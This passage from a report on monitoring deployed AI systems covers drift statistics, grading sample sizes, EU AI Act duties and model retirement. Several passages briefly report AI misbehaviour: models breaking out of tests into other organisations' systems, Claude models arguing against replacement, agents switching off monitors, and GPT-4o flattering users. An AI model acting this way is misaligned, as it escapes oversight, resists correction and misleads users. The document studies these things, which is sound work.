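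The shop then grades a sample of the conversations. A random sample lets it estimate how often the chatbot fails overall. Staff can also pick out conversations that probably went badly, such as those where the customer demanded to speak to a person. They find more faults per hour that way, but they can't use the result directly as an overall failure rate.

People or other models can do the grading, and both make mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged whether replies about mental health were acceptable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they had decided by tossing coins, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. A model can grade far more conversations than a clinician can, but the company has to check the model's grades against people's. It has to check again whenever it replaces the grading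 model, because a stricter grader can make an unchanged chatbot look worse.

User reports are cheap to collect and can reveal faults nobody thought to look for, as they did with Claude, but they are a poor measure of how common a fault is. People at the NIST workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy.

Outcomes are usually the best evidence of how well a model works, but they can arrive very late. Banks use models called scorecards to predict which borrowers will default, which usually means missing three payments within a year. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank can compare the predictions with the results only when that year ends. By then, the bank has used the same model to make lending decisions for another 12 months. Banks therefore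 also monitor the model's inputs, which they have immediately.

### When the inputs change

The usual measure in banking is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides its customers into groups. It then compares each group's share when it built the model, e (for expected), with the share now, a (for actual):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no group can make the total smaller and changes in different groups can't cancel out. Here is an invented example with three age groups:

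| Age | e | a | (a − e) ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.0839 |
| 30 to 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Over 50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0535 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1374 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means action is needed. The bank's customers have therefore changed moderately.

If the model predicts default equally well at every age, the bank loses nothing when the mix of ages changes. If the age groups stay the same but interest rates rise, the index is zero, yet people who could have repaid at the old rates begin to default. For example, ten out of 100 customers might default when the model predicted five. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that inflation and interest rates can cause this kind of trouble while the inputs look stable.

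Both situations occur in practice. The flattering version of GPT-4o did harm because the model itself had changed, without any shift in the inputs from its users. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift without apparent harm. The study tested a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 X-rays taken at three hospital sites in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. A program that compared the images and the model's outputs detected the shift, with some delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

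Some patients may be worse off even when the average is stable. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients, the results for individual conditions changed more than the average. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat every shift as a fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also describes the link between shifts in inputs and actual losses in performance as weak.

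*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter from a training course, interprets the X-ray case differently, saying that tracking accuracy failed to detect the shift. But if accuracy really didn't change, tracking it gave the right answer. Kore and colleagues more usefully suggest that when outcomes are slow or expensive to collect, a hospital can use a shift in the inputs to decide when to pay for a new set of diagnoses and measure accuracy again.

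### Alarms that come from chance

The rule of thumb also ignores how many cases the bank has. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out how the index behaves when nothing has changed. If the expected shares are fixed and there are k groups and m new cases, the index multiplied by m approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is k − 1. The average index is then about

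(k − 1) / m

With ten groups and 50 cases, that is 9/50, or 0.18. Chance alone would produce a "moderate change" most of the time.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring for a system with 14 inputs and no real change. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the drift index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two days on average when there were 200.

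Large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million customers, even a trivial change in their ages will be statistically significant. A bank therefore has to check both whether a change is real and whether it is big enough to matter.

The number of inputs matters too. If a company checks 20 independent inputs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

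As with the sepsis alarm, a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

Researchers are trying to build monitors that respond only to harmful shifts without waiting for outcomes. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, test one for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new cases while still getting a set of old cases right. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the model makes more errors on the old cases. The aims conflict less when the new cases are very different, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm.

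Across 14 datasets, this method detected harmful shifts at least as well as the 15 other methods it was compared with, and it handled harmless shifts better. That is promising, but the main comparison used settings chosen partly using data already known to have shifted, which a real deployer wouldn't have. The mathematical guarantee that the method will detect a shift applies only to extreme cases. Nguyen and colleagues checked the guarantee's main condition on ten datasets, and it held on none. A bank would still need to compare predictions with repayments when they came in.

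### How many conversations it takes

A company that can grade its system's outputs doesn't need to guess from the inputs, but it may need an enormous number of grades. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company wants to notice if that doubles to 20. Call the two rates p₁ and p₂. The number of graded conversations it needs in each period is about

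n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. Putting in the rates gives

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

A service with 10 million conversations a day collects the roughly 235,000 needed for each period in about 34 minutes. One with 1,000 a day would need 235 days, even if it graded every conversation. If people did the grading at one conversation a minute, each period would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

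Common faults are much easier to detect. To notice a rise from 10% to 20%, the company needs only about 200 conversations per period.

An inexpensive filter can reduce the grading needed for rare faults. If it picks out 1% of conversations and those contain 90% of the dangerous answers, a doubling in the rate of dangerous answers would appear among the selected conversations as a rise from 0.9% to 1.8%. Grading about 2,600 of them per period would be enough to detect it. About 260,000 conversations must still pass through the filter to supply that many, so the company does less grading but doesn't detect the change any sooner. It also needs to grade a small random sample of the other 99%, in case a new kind of failure appears there.

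Detectors for rare events can also produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, then in a million messages it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 ordinary messages, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

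The company could subtract the false flags it expects, but only if it knew their rate very precisely. If the detector wrongly flagged 1.1 messages in 1,000 instead of 1.0, the extra 100 false flags would equal the number of real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly.

### Objections to monitoring

One objection to monitoring is that it invades people's privacy. Users tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a company that monitors its chatbot may store these conversations and let staff read them. Even with names removed, times and other details can still identify someone. A company can delete logs quickly, or have a model summarise many conversations at once so that staff don't read individual ones. Such protections can hide what engineers need to see, and Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its search for the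 faults in Claude. Privacy is a strong reason to keep less data and limit who can read it, but a weaker reason to stop monitoring, because users also benefit when a company notices that its chatbot is giving them bad advice. Some useful measurements, such as the share of requests each server handles, don't require anyone to read a conversation.

False alarms are a more practical complaint. If most alarms are false, engineers start to ignore the monitor or turn it off, much as nurses at Michigan lost patience with the sepsis alerts. An alarm is of little use if nobody would act on it, so it helps to decide beforehand what staff should do in response to each one. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, notes that current health care guidance calls for this. For example, staff might respond to a shift in the inputs by grading 200 conversations, then roll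 back the system only if the failure rate had risen.

Small deployers may have too little data to detect changes quickly. In one of Kore and colleagues' experiments, their detector missed every increase in the proportion of male patients when it had only 500 images. With 4,000 images it detected an increase of 40%, but a small provider could need months to take that many X-rays. A supplier can help by pooling its customers' data. If 235 customers each have 1,000 conversations a day, together they have enough in one day to detect the doubling described above. But pooling can hide a fault that affects only one customer, and it requires the customers to share their logs. A small deployer can monitor for common faults at reasonable cost. Rare faults that could do serious harm require another safeguard, such as having a person check each answer before anyone acts on it.

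Monitoring can also fail because everyone assumes that someone else is doing it. People at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems found. The law settles part of this in some places. Elsewhere, it makes sense to give each task to whoever has the information it requires. With the hospital chatbot, the developer would track changes to the model, the firm would grade conversations, and the hospital would follow what happened to patients. They would also need to agree on one person who can switch the chatbot off without waiting for the other two organisations.

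Monitors also miss problems, and people or even the monitored agents sometimes switch them off. A lack of alarms is therefore reassuring only if someone regularly tests the monitor.

### How often to check

One person at the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" How often a company needs to check a system depends mainly on how much harm a fault can do before the next check. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time and the company checks every T days, it will run for T/2 days on average before the first check that could reveal it.

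If the chatbot's dangerous answers double from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, a service handling 10 million conversations a day will give 1,000 extra dangerous answers daily. On average, about 3,500 of these would occur before the next check if the company checked weekly, and 500 if it checked daily. At 1,000 conversations a day, the same fault causes one extra dangerous answer every ten days, so an average of only 1.5 would occur before a monthly check. A service that small would need far longer than a month to detect the doubling anyway.

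More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise two or three a year if run weekly on new data, and about 18 if run daily.

Many faults follow a change that the company itself has made, as happened with the GPT-4o update and all three changes to Claude Code, so checking on a fixed timetable is not enough. The most useful time to check is just after a new model, system prompt or tool goes live, or when a new group of people starts using the system. Regular checks are still necessary for changes outside the company's control, such as a rise in interest rates or a new disease.

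Less monitoring is enough when mistakes are minor, easy to see and easy to reverse. If a program suggests labels for a shop's product photos and an employee approves each one, the shop could count how often the employee corrects a label and review the program more closely a few times a year. A loan model needs more monitoring, perhaps a monthly check of its inputs and a comparison of its predictions with repayments as they come in. If an agent can delete a customer's files, someone should approve each deletion beforehand, however often the agent is reviewed.

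A long record without problems is also a reason to check less often, if the system and its users stay much the same. Rao and colleagues quote a researcher who asks whether developers should stop re-evaluating a model once more powerful ones are in use. That seems the wrong test, because a newer model doesn't protect people who still depend on the old one. Many hospitals, for example, kept Epic's first sepsis model long after its successor came out.

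## The European Union's duty to monitor AI over its lifetime

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a company that sells an AI system for certain sensitive uses to collect data on the system's performance for as long as it lasts. Most of the detailed duties have yet to begin, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026.

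### Who has duties, and for which systems

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything beyond private purposes.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. For example, an employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants gives it a high-risk purpose, and so takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

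A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to check under existing EU law, as with many medical devices. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, policing or border control. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a small clerical task. The provider can't argue this for a system that profiles people, so a program that ranks job applicants is always high-risk.

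### Monitoring throughout a system's lifetime

*Article 72* of the EU's amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the pre-release requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

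The Act doesn't define "lifetime". If a provider releases a system in 2028 and stops selling it in 2033, but one customer uses it until 2040, the most sensible reading is that monitoring continues until 2040, because the system still affects people. The duty to keep documents may end sooner. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality-management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after release. If the ten years run from the first release, the provider could throw these papers away in 2038 and monitor the system for two more years without them.

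Providers often depend on other companies for the information they need. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model to have a written agreement setting out what information and technical access the supplier will give. People at the NIST workshops said that companies can't see enough of each other's systems, and the agreement should ease that problem. But it won't help with a change that nobody thought to include, such as a new setting on the supplier's servers.

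### Trying a system on real people before release

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A company can lawfully test an unreleased high-risk system on real people in two ways.

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme run by a public authority, unlike an engineer's sandbox. Companies use it to develop and test systems for a limited time under an agreed plan. Every member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), processing personal data in a sandbox may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. For example, a recruitment firm could rerun last year's applications there, but could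 not use the results to reject anyone.

A sandbox can also include supervised trials in real conditions. A company that tests in real conditions outside a sandbox must meet the conditions of Article 60. It submits a testing plan to the national authority and registers the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, its silence counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains. Participants must normally give informed consent beforehand and can leave at any time. The company must protect vulnerable people and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more.

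These limits protect participants but restrict what the test can show. People who consent to an experimental hiring program may differ from those who refuse, so the participants aren't a random sample of future applicants. If the program predicts who will stay in a job for six months, a six-month test will end before almost any results are in. Even with the full extension, the firm would see results only for people hired in the first six months. Monitoring after release is therefore necessary even when a company has tested its system on real people.

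### A recruitment system from release to recall

Suppose a small Dutch firm sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs by how likely they are to stay for six months. It releases the program on 1 February 2028, when the postponed duties will apply. Before release, the firm assesses whether the program meets the Act's requirements, writes its monitoring plan and registers the program in an EU database. The firm states in the instructions that 80% of recommended applicants stay for six months. Twenty-five employers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany buy the program.

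The employers are deployers, so they must follow *Article 26* in the Commission's text. Each employer must use the program as instructed and give a competent person the authority to oversee it. It must tell applicants that the program helps to make decisions about them, and ensure that any data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the program and keep its logs for a period that suits the program's purpose, and for at least six months. An applicant hired on 1 March will reach six months on 1 September, when the minimum period ends. If the employer deleted the log then, nobody could compare the ranking with the result, so the firm should specify a longer period in its instructions.

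In 2029 the job market improves and people leave warehouse jobs sooner. The share of recommended applicants who stay falls from 80% to 70%. An employer that hires 40 people a quarter can't reliably see this, because the standard error of its figure is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 points, and the fall is only 1.6 times as large. If all 25 employers share their results, the firm has 1,000 hires a quarter. The standard error is then about 1.3 points, and the fall is unmistakable. This is a good reason to make the provider responsible for most of the monitoring, though the firm still depends on employers to send it the results.

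The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, so it isn't clear that 70% breaks the law. But the program no longer performs as its instructions claim, and the firm would be wise to treat that as a breach. Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its customers. The firm retrains the program on recent data.

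On 9 July 2029 a German employer finds that the retrained program ranks applicants over 50 below younger people with the same qualifications. This is more serious than the loss of accuracy because EU law bans age discrimination in hiring, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting such incidents.

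| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, without undue delay | Employer | Suspend use, and inform the firm and the national authority |
| From 9 July | Firm | Investigate the cause and assess the risk |
| By 24 July at the latest | Firm | Report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened |
| Within seven days of receiving the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures |
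| Once the firm knows it can't fix the fault | Firm | Withdraw and recall the program |
| Until 1 February 2038 | Firm | Keep the documents listed in Article 18 |

If the program has harmed applicants in several countries, this may count as a widespread infringement, which the firm would have to report within two days rather than 15. The two-day deadline also applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. When someone has died, the deadline is ten days. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

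While it investigates, the firm must tell the authorities before changing the program in any way that could hide the cause. Otherwise, an engineer who retrained the program again on 10 July might remove both the bias and the evidence of how it arose. Saving an exact copy first would help preserve that evidence, and the employer's suspension of the program prevents further harm there in the meantime.

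In August the firm gives up on a repair. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply, but it doesn't stop the 25 employers from using the program they already have. To stop them, the firm needs a recall, which means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The firm can switch the program off if it runs on the firm's servers, but if employers run their own copies, the firm has to make sure that each one stops.

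### What applies in December 2026

None of these dates would bind the firm in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 18, 20 and 26 of the Act. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

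Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. The Omnibus amended parts of that chapter but didn't change the date the chapter took effect, so *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date incident reporting came into force. A company could reasonably conclude that it already has to monitor its high-risk systems and report incidents.

The monitoring duty is in force, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet. The rule that determines which systems are high-risk has been postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems released before the new dates, which covers every system now on the market, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption's wording is awkward, because one part of the chapter it refers to took effect in 2025, but the Omnibus's explanation of the exemption supports this reading.

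The exemption for older systems matters more in the long run than the delay. A company that releases a recruitment program in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged can keep selling it for years without the Act's monitoring duties. But a model can become less accurate even if its design stays the same, as Vela and colleagues found in their tests of ageing models. The exemption may even discourage improvements, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to private systems, but neither contains the same duty to measure performance.

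### General-purpose models and escaped tests

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they have no single purpose to classify. The strictest apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and keep them secure. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Unlike Article 73, it sets no limit in days.

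These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the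 Commission planned to open formal investigations that month but might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, citing its exemption for testing before release. However, a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

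That is a reasonable policy, but the Act's wording does not support it well. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, not on whether the test stayed contained. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that may not help the Commission either. The Act uses that term for a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody had planned such a trial on Hugging Face.

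The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The mention of development would mean little if the Act exempted everything a company did before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, in which the incidents count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that a developer becomes a model's provider only by releasing it, so the duty doesn't begin until then. The outcome may differ between incidents, because the exemption doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market.

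### Two American approaches

The closest US equivalent covers only the federal government. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies use AI. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before use and monitor it afterwards. An agency that can't meet the memorandum's minimum practices has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The duty therefore falls on the agency making the decisions, which also judges its own compliance. A private employer that bought the Dutch firm's program would have no duties under the memorandum.

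The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has concentrated on how to let an AI device change after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change, which discourages it from retraining a model that has become less accurate. It can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if its AUROC stays above 0.80.

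Under a similar rule in the EU's Act, the provider of a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for a change it described in the original one. Neither rule would by itself reveal that an unchanged model was performing worse because the patients were different. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, but an alarm that slowly misses more cases may never produce a report, because doctors can attribute each death to the disease. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in use, so it had not settled that question either.

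### Are the duties too heavy or too vague?

Critics of the Act can point out that the EU, in explaining the delay, accepts that the burden on companies has been heavier than expected. Lifelong monitoring is a particular problem for small providers because the cost doesn't fall in line with sales. If the Dutch firm spends eight days a year checking its program for 25 employers, it may spend nearly as long when only one is left. It then has a reason to recall a program that still works, just to end the duty.

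The Act requires only monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Small companies can also use simpler documents, and their fines for breaking most provider duties can't exceed 3% of turnover, or €60,000 for a firm with sales of €2 million. If that firm had only one customer left, it could reasonably check its program once a year instead of every quarter. It would still have to check for discrimination, because the Omnibus requires small companies to provide the same level of protection as large ones. That seems fair to applicants, who lose just as much when a small firm's program wrongly rejects them.

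Proportionality answers the complaint about vagueness less well, because it is one of the vague terms. The firm can't know in advance whether an inspector will accept annual checks, and the Act doesn't specify which data are relevant or how large a fall in accuracy matters. NIST found few monitoring methods that practitioners trust, so the firm can't simply copy an established one. A single numerical limit wouldn't work for both a sepsis alarm and a hiring program, but the Commission could publish worked examples for each kind of system.

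Vague duties may also reward companies that monitor their systems less carefully. The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a firm that never compares its rankings by age has nothing to report. The requirement to collect data actively is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if authorities ask what a provider measured as well as what it found.

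The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which leaves companies freer to choose methods that suit them but less certain that their choice is lawful. The Commission must publish both by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment systems.

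## Retiring an AI system

Old software can do harm years after its owner has stopped using it. A well-documented example comes from automated trading and involved no AI. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of code it had last used in 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of small omissions over nine years.

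### The code on the eighth server

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg could no longer stop by itself once it started.

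In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, and the engineers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if they removed Power Peg from every server. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

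Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, much like a canary release. But the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so there were probably no flagged orders before then to reveal the mistake. When flagged orders arrived, the eighth server started Power Peg. In 45 minutes SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

The engineers then tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because orders kept arriving with the flag and the older software on those servers ran Power Peg too.

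Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, almost 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

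The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation, a retest in 2005 or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013), much less than it had lost in trading. An automatic limit on orders would have contained the damage however old the code was, so old software was only part of the problem. Still, Knight had retired Power Peg without decommissioning it, and for nine years nobody had a reason to look at it.

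Old AI models can be neglected in the same way. Engineers keep changing the servers and software that old and new models share, mostly to suit the new ones. Staff also have less reason to examine a model with few users. Other programs may still depend on the old model, its access keys may still work, and its logs may still contain personal data.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic announced on 30 June 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it gave more than six months for Opus 3.

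During those months, the compiler fault of August 2025 affected Opus 3, but Anthropic reported this only after announcing that it had resolved the fault. One would expect such a delay if Anthropic had been watching the older model less closely, though the delay doesn't prove that.

Before the retirement, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it deprecates about the model's development and use, keep a report, and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

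Anthropic gave four reasons for its promises. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company calls its most speculative reason. The fourth reason is safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and earlier models argued against being replaced, and Opus 4 misbehaved when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if they have less reason to find retirement threatening. The promises may have this effect, but the company gives no evidence that they do. It could test this by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model about the promises.

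Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that in an interview the model described itself as "at peace" with retirement and expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, where the model was to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them.

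The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* argues that vulnerable people already tend to believe chatbots are conscious, and that a company encourages this belief when it writes about a model's wellbeing or gives a model a newsletter. The article calls this gambling with people's mental health for publicity. The criticism has some force against the interview, because Anthropic accepts that context can bias a model's answers and had told Opus 3 how users felt about it before the model said it was at peace. The criticism is much weaker against keeping the weights, which would be useful to researchers even if models had no experiences.

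Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, M in the formula B = f(M, S, C), but they are only part of a working system. If Anthropic restored a model in ten years with a different system prompt and on different chips, the model might behave differently from the one users remember.

Anthropic has retired Opus 3 but still serves it to paying users, so it still needs to monitor the model. Opus 3 is an exception because serving old models is expensive. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves, and it hasn't promised continued access to others. When it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after giving notice, requests to that model began to fail.

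### GPT-4o's two retirements

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Most users got no notice. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that only business and education customers on certain plans could keep using the old models for 60 days. After a day of complaints, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. Four days later he announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future deprecation, as quoted in Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025).

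On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how much the model mattered to the people who could use it. Altman had restored it only for paying users, so if the figure refers to everyone who uses ChatGPT, the share among those with access was higher. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

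GPT-4o didn't disappear all at once. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Left ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 17 February | The API lost the version that followed ChatGPT's updates |
| 3 April | Left the custom chatbots that business and education customers had built |
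| August | A fixed version from November 2024 was still available through the API |

A company whose software used the fixed version might not have noticed the retirement. But many of the people who protested wanted the later version, and OpenAI had kept no fixed copy of it in the API.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined why people objected to the first removal of GPT-4o, using 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about rights (28% against 15%), but they weren't clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

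Wu collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

Neither study can show how many users were upset, because people who post under a protest hashtag aren't a random sample of users. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270. They are more useful for showing that people objected for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Someone who relies on a model for work mainly needs time to test a replacement, while longer notice mostly postpones the loss for someone attached to the model. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one.

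Keeping a model available also has risks if users' attachment to it is harmful. The Decoder reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions to save GPT-4o, and that doctors had linked the model to psychotic episodes. A company that leaves such a model available to the people most attached to it has a strong reason to monitor it closely.

OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026, it announced that ChatGPT users could keep using GPT-4.5 for another 30 days and o3 for another 90 (*Model Release Notes*). It is unclear whether the protests caused this.

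### A successor is a new deployment

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved old conversations and custom chatbots (versions of ChatGPT with instructions written by a user or company) to newer models. The instructions and users stayed the same but the model changed, so the old test results no longer applied. The same instruction can affect two models very differently, as Vishwarupe and colleagues found when they asked models to state their assumptions.

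In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They wrote 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated grader scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
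| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
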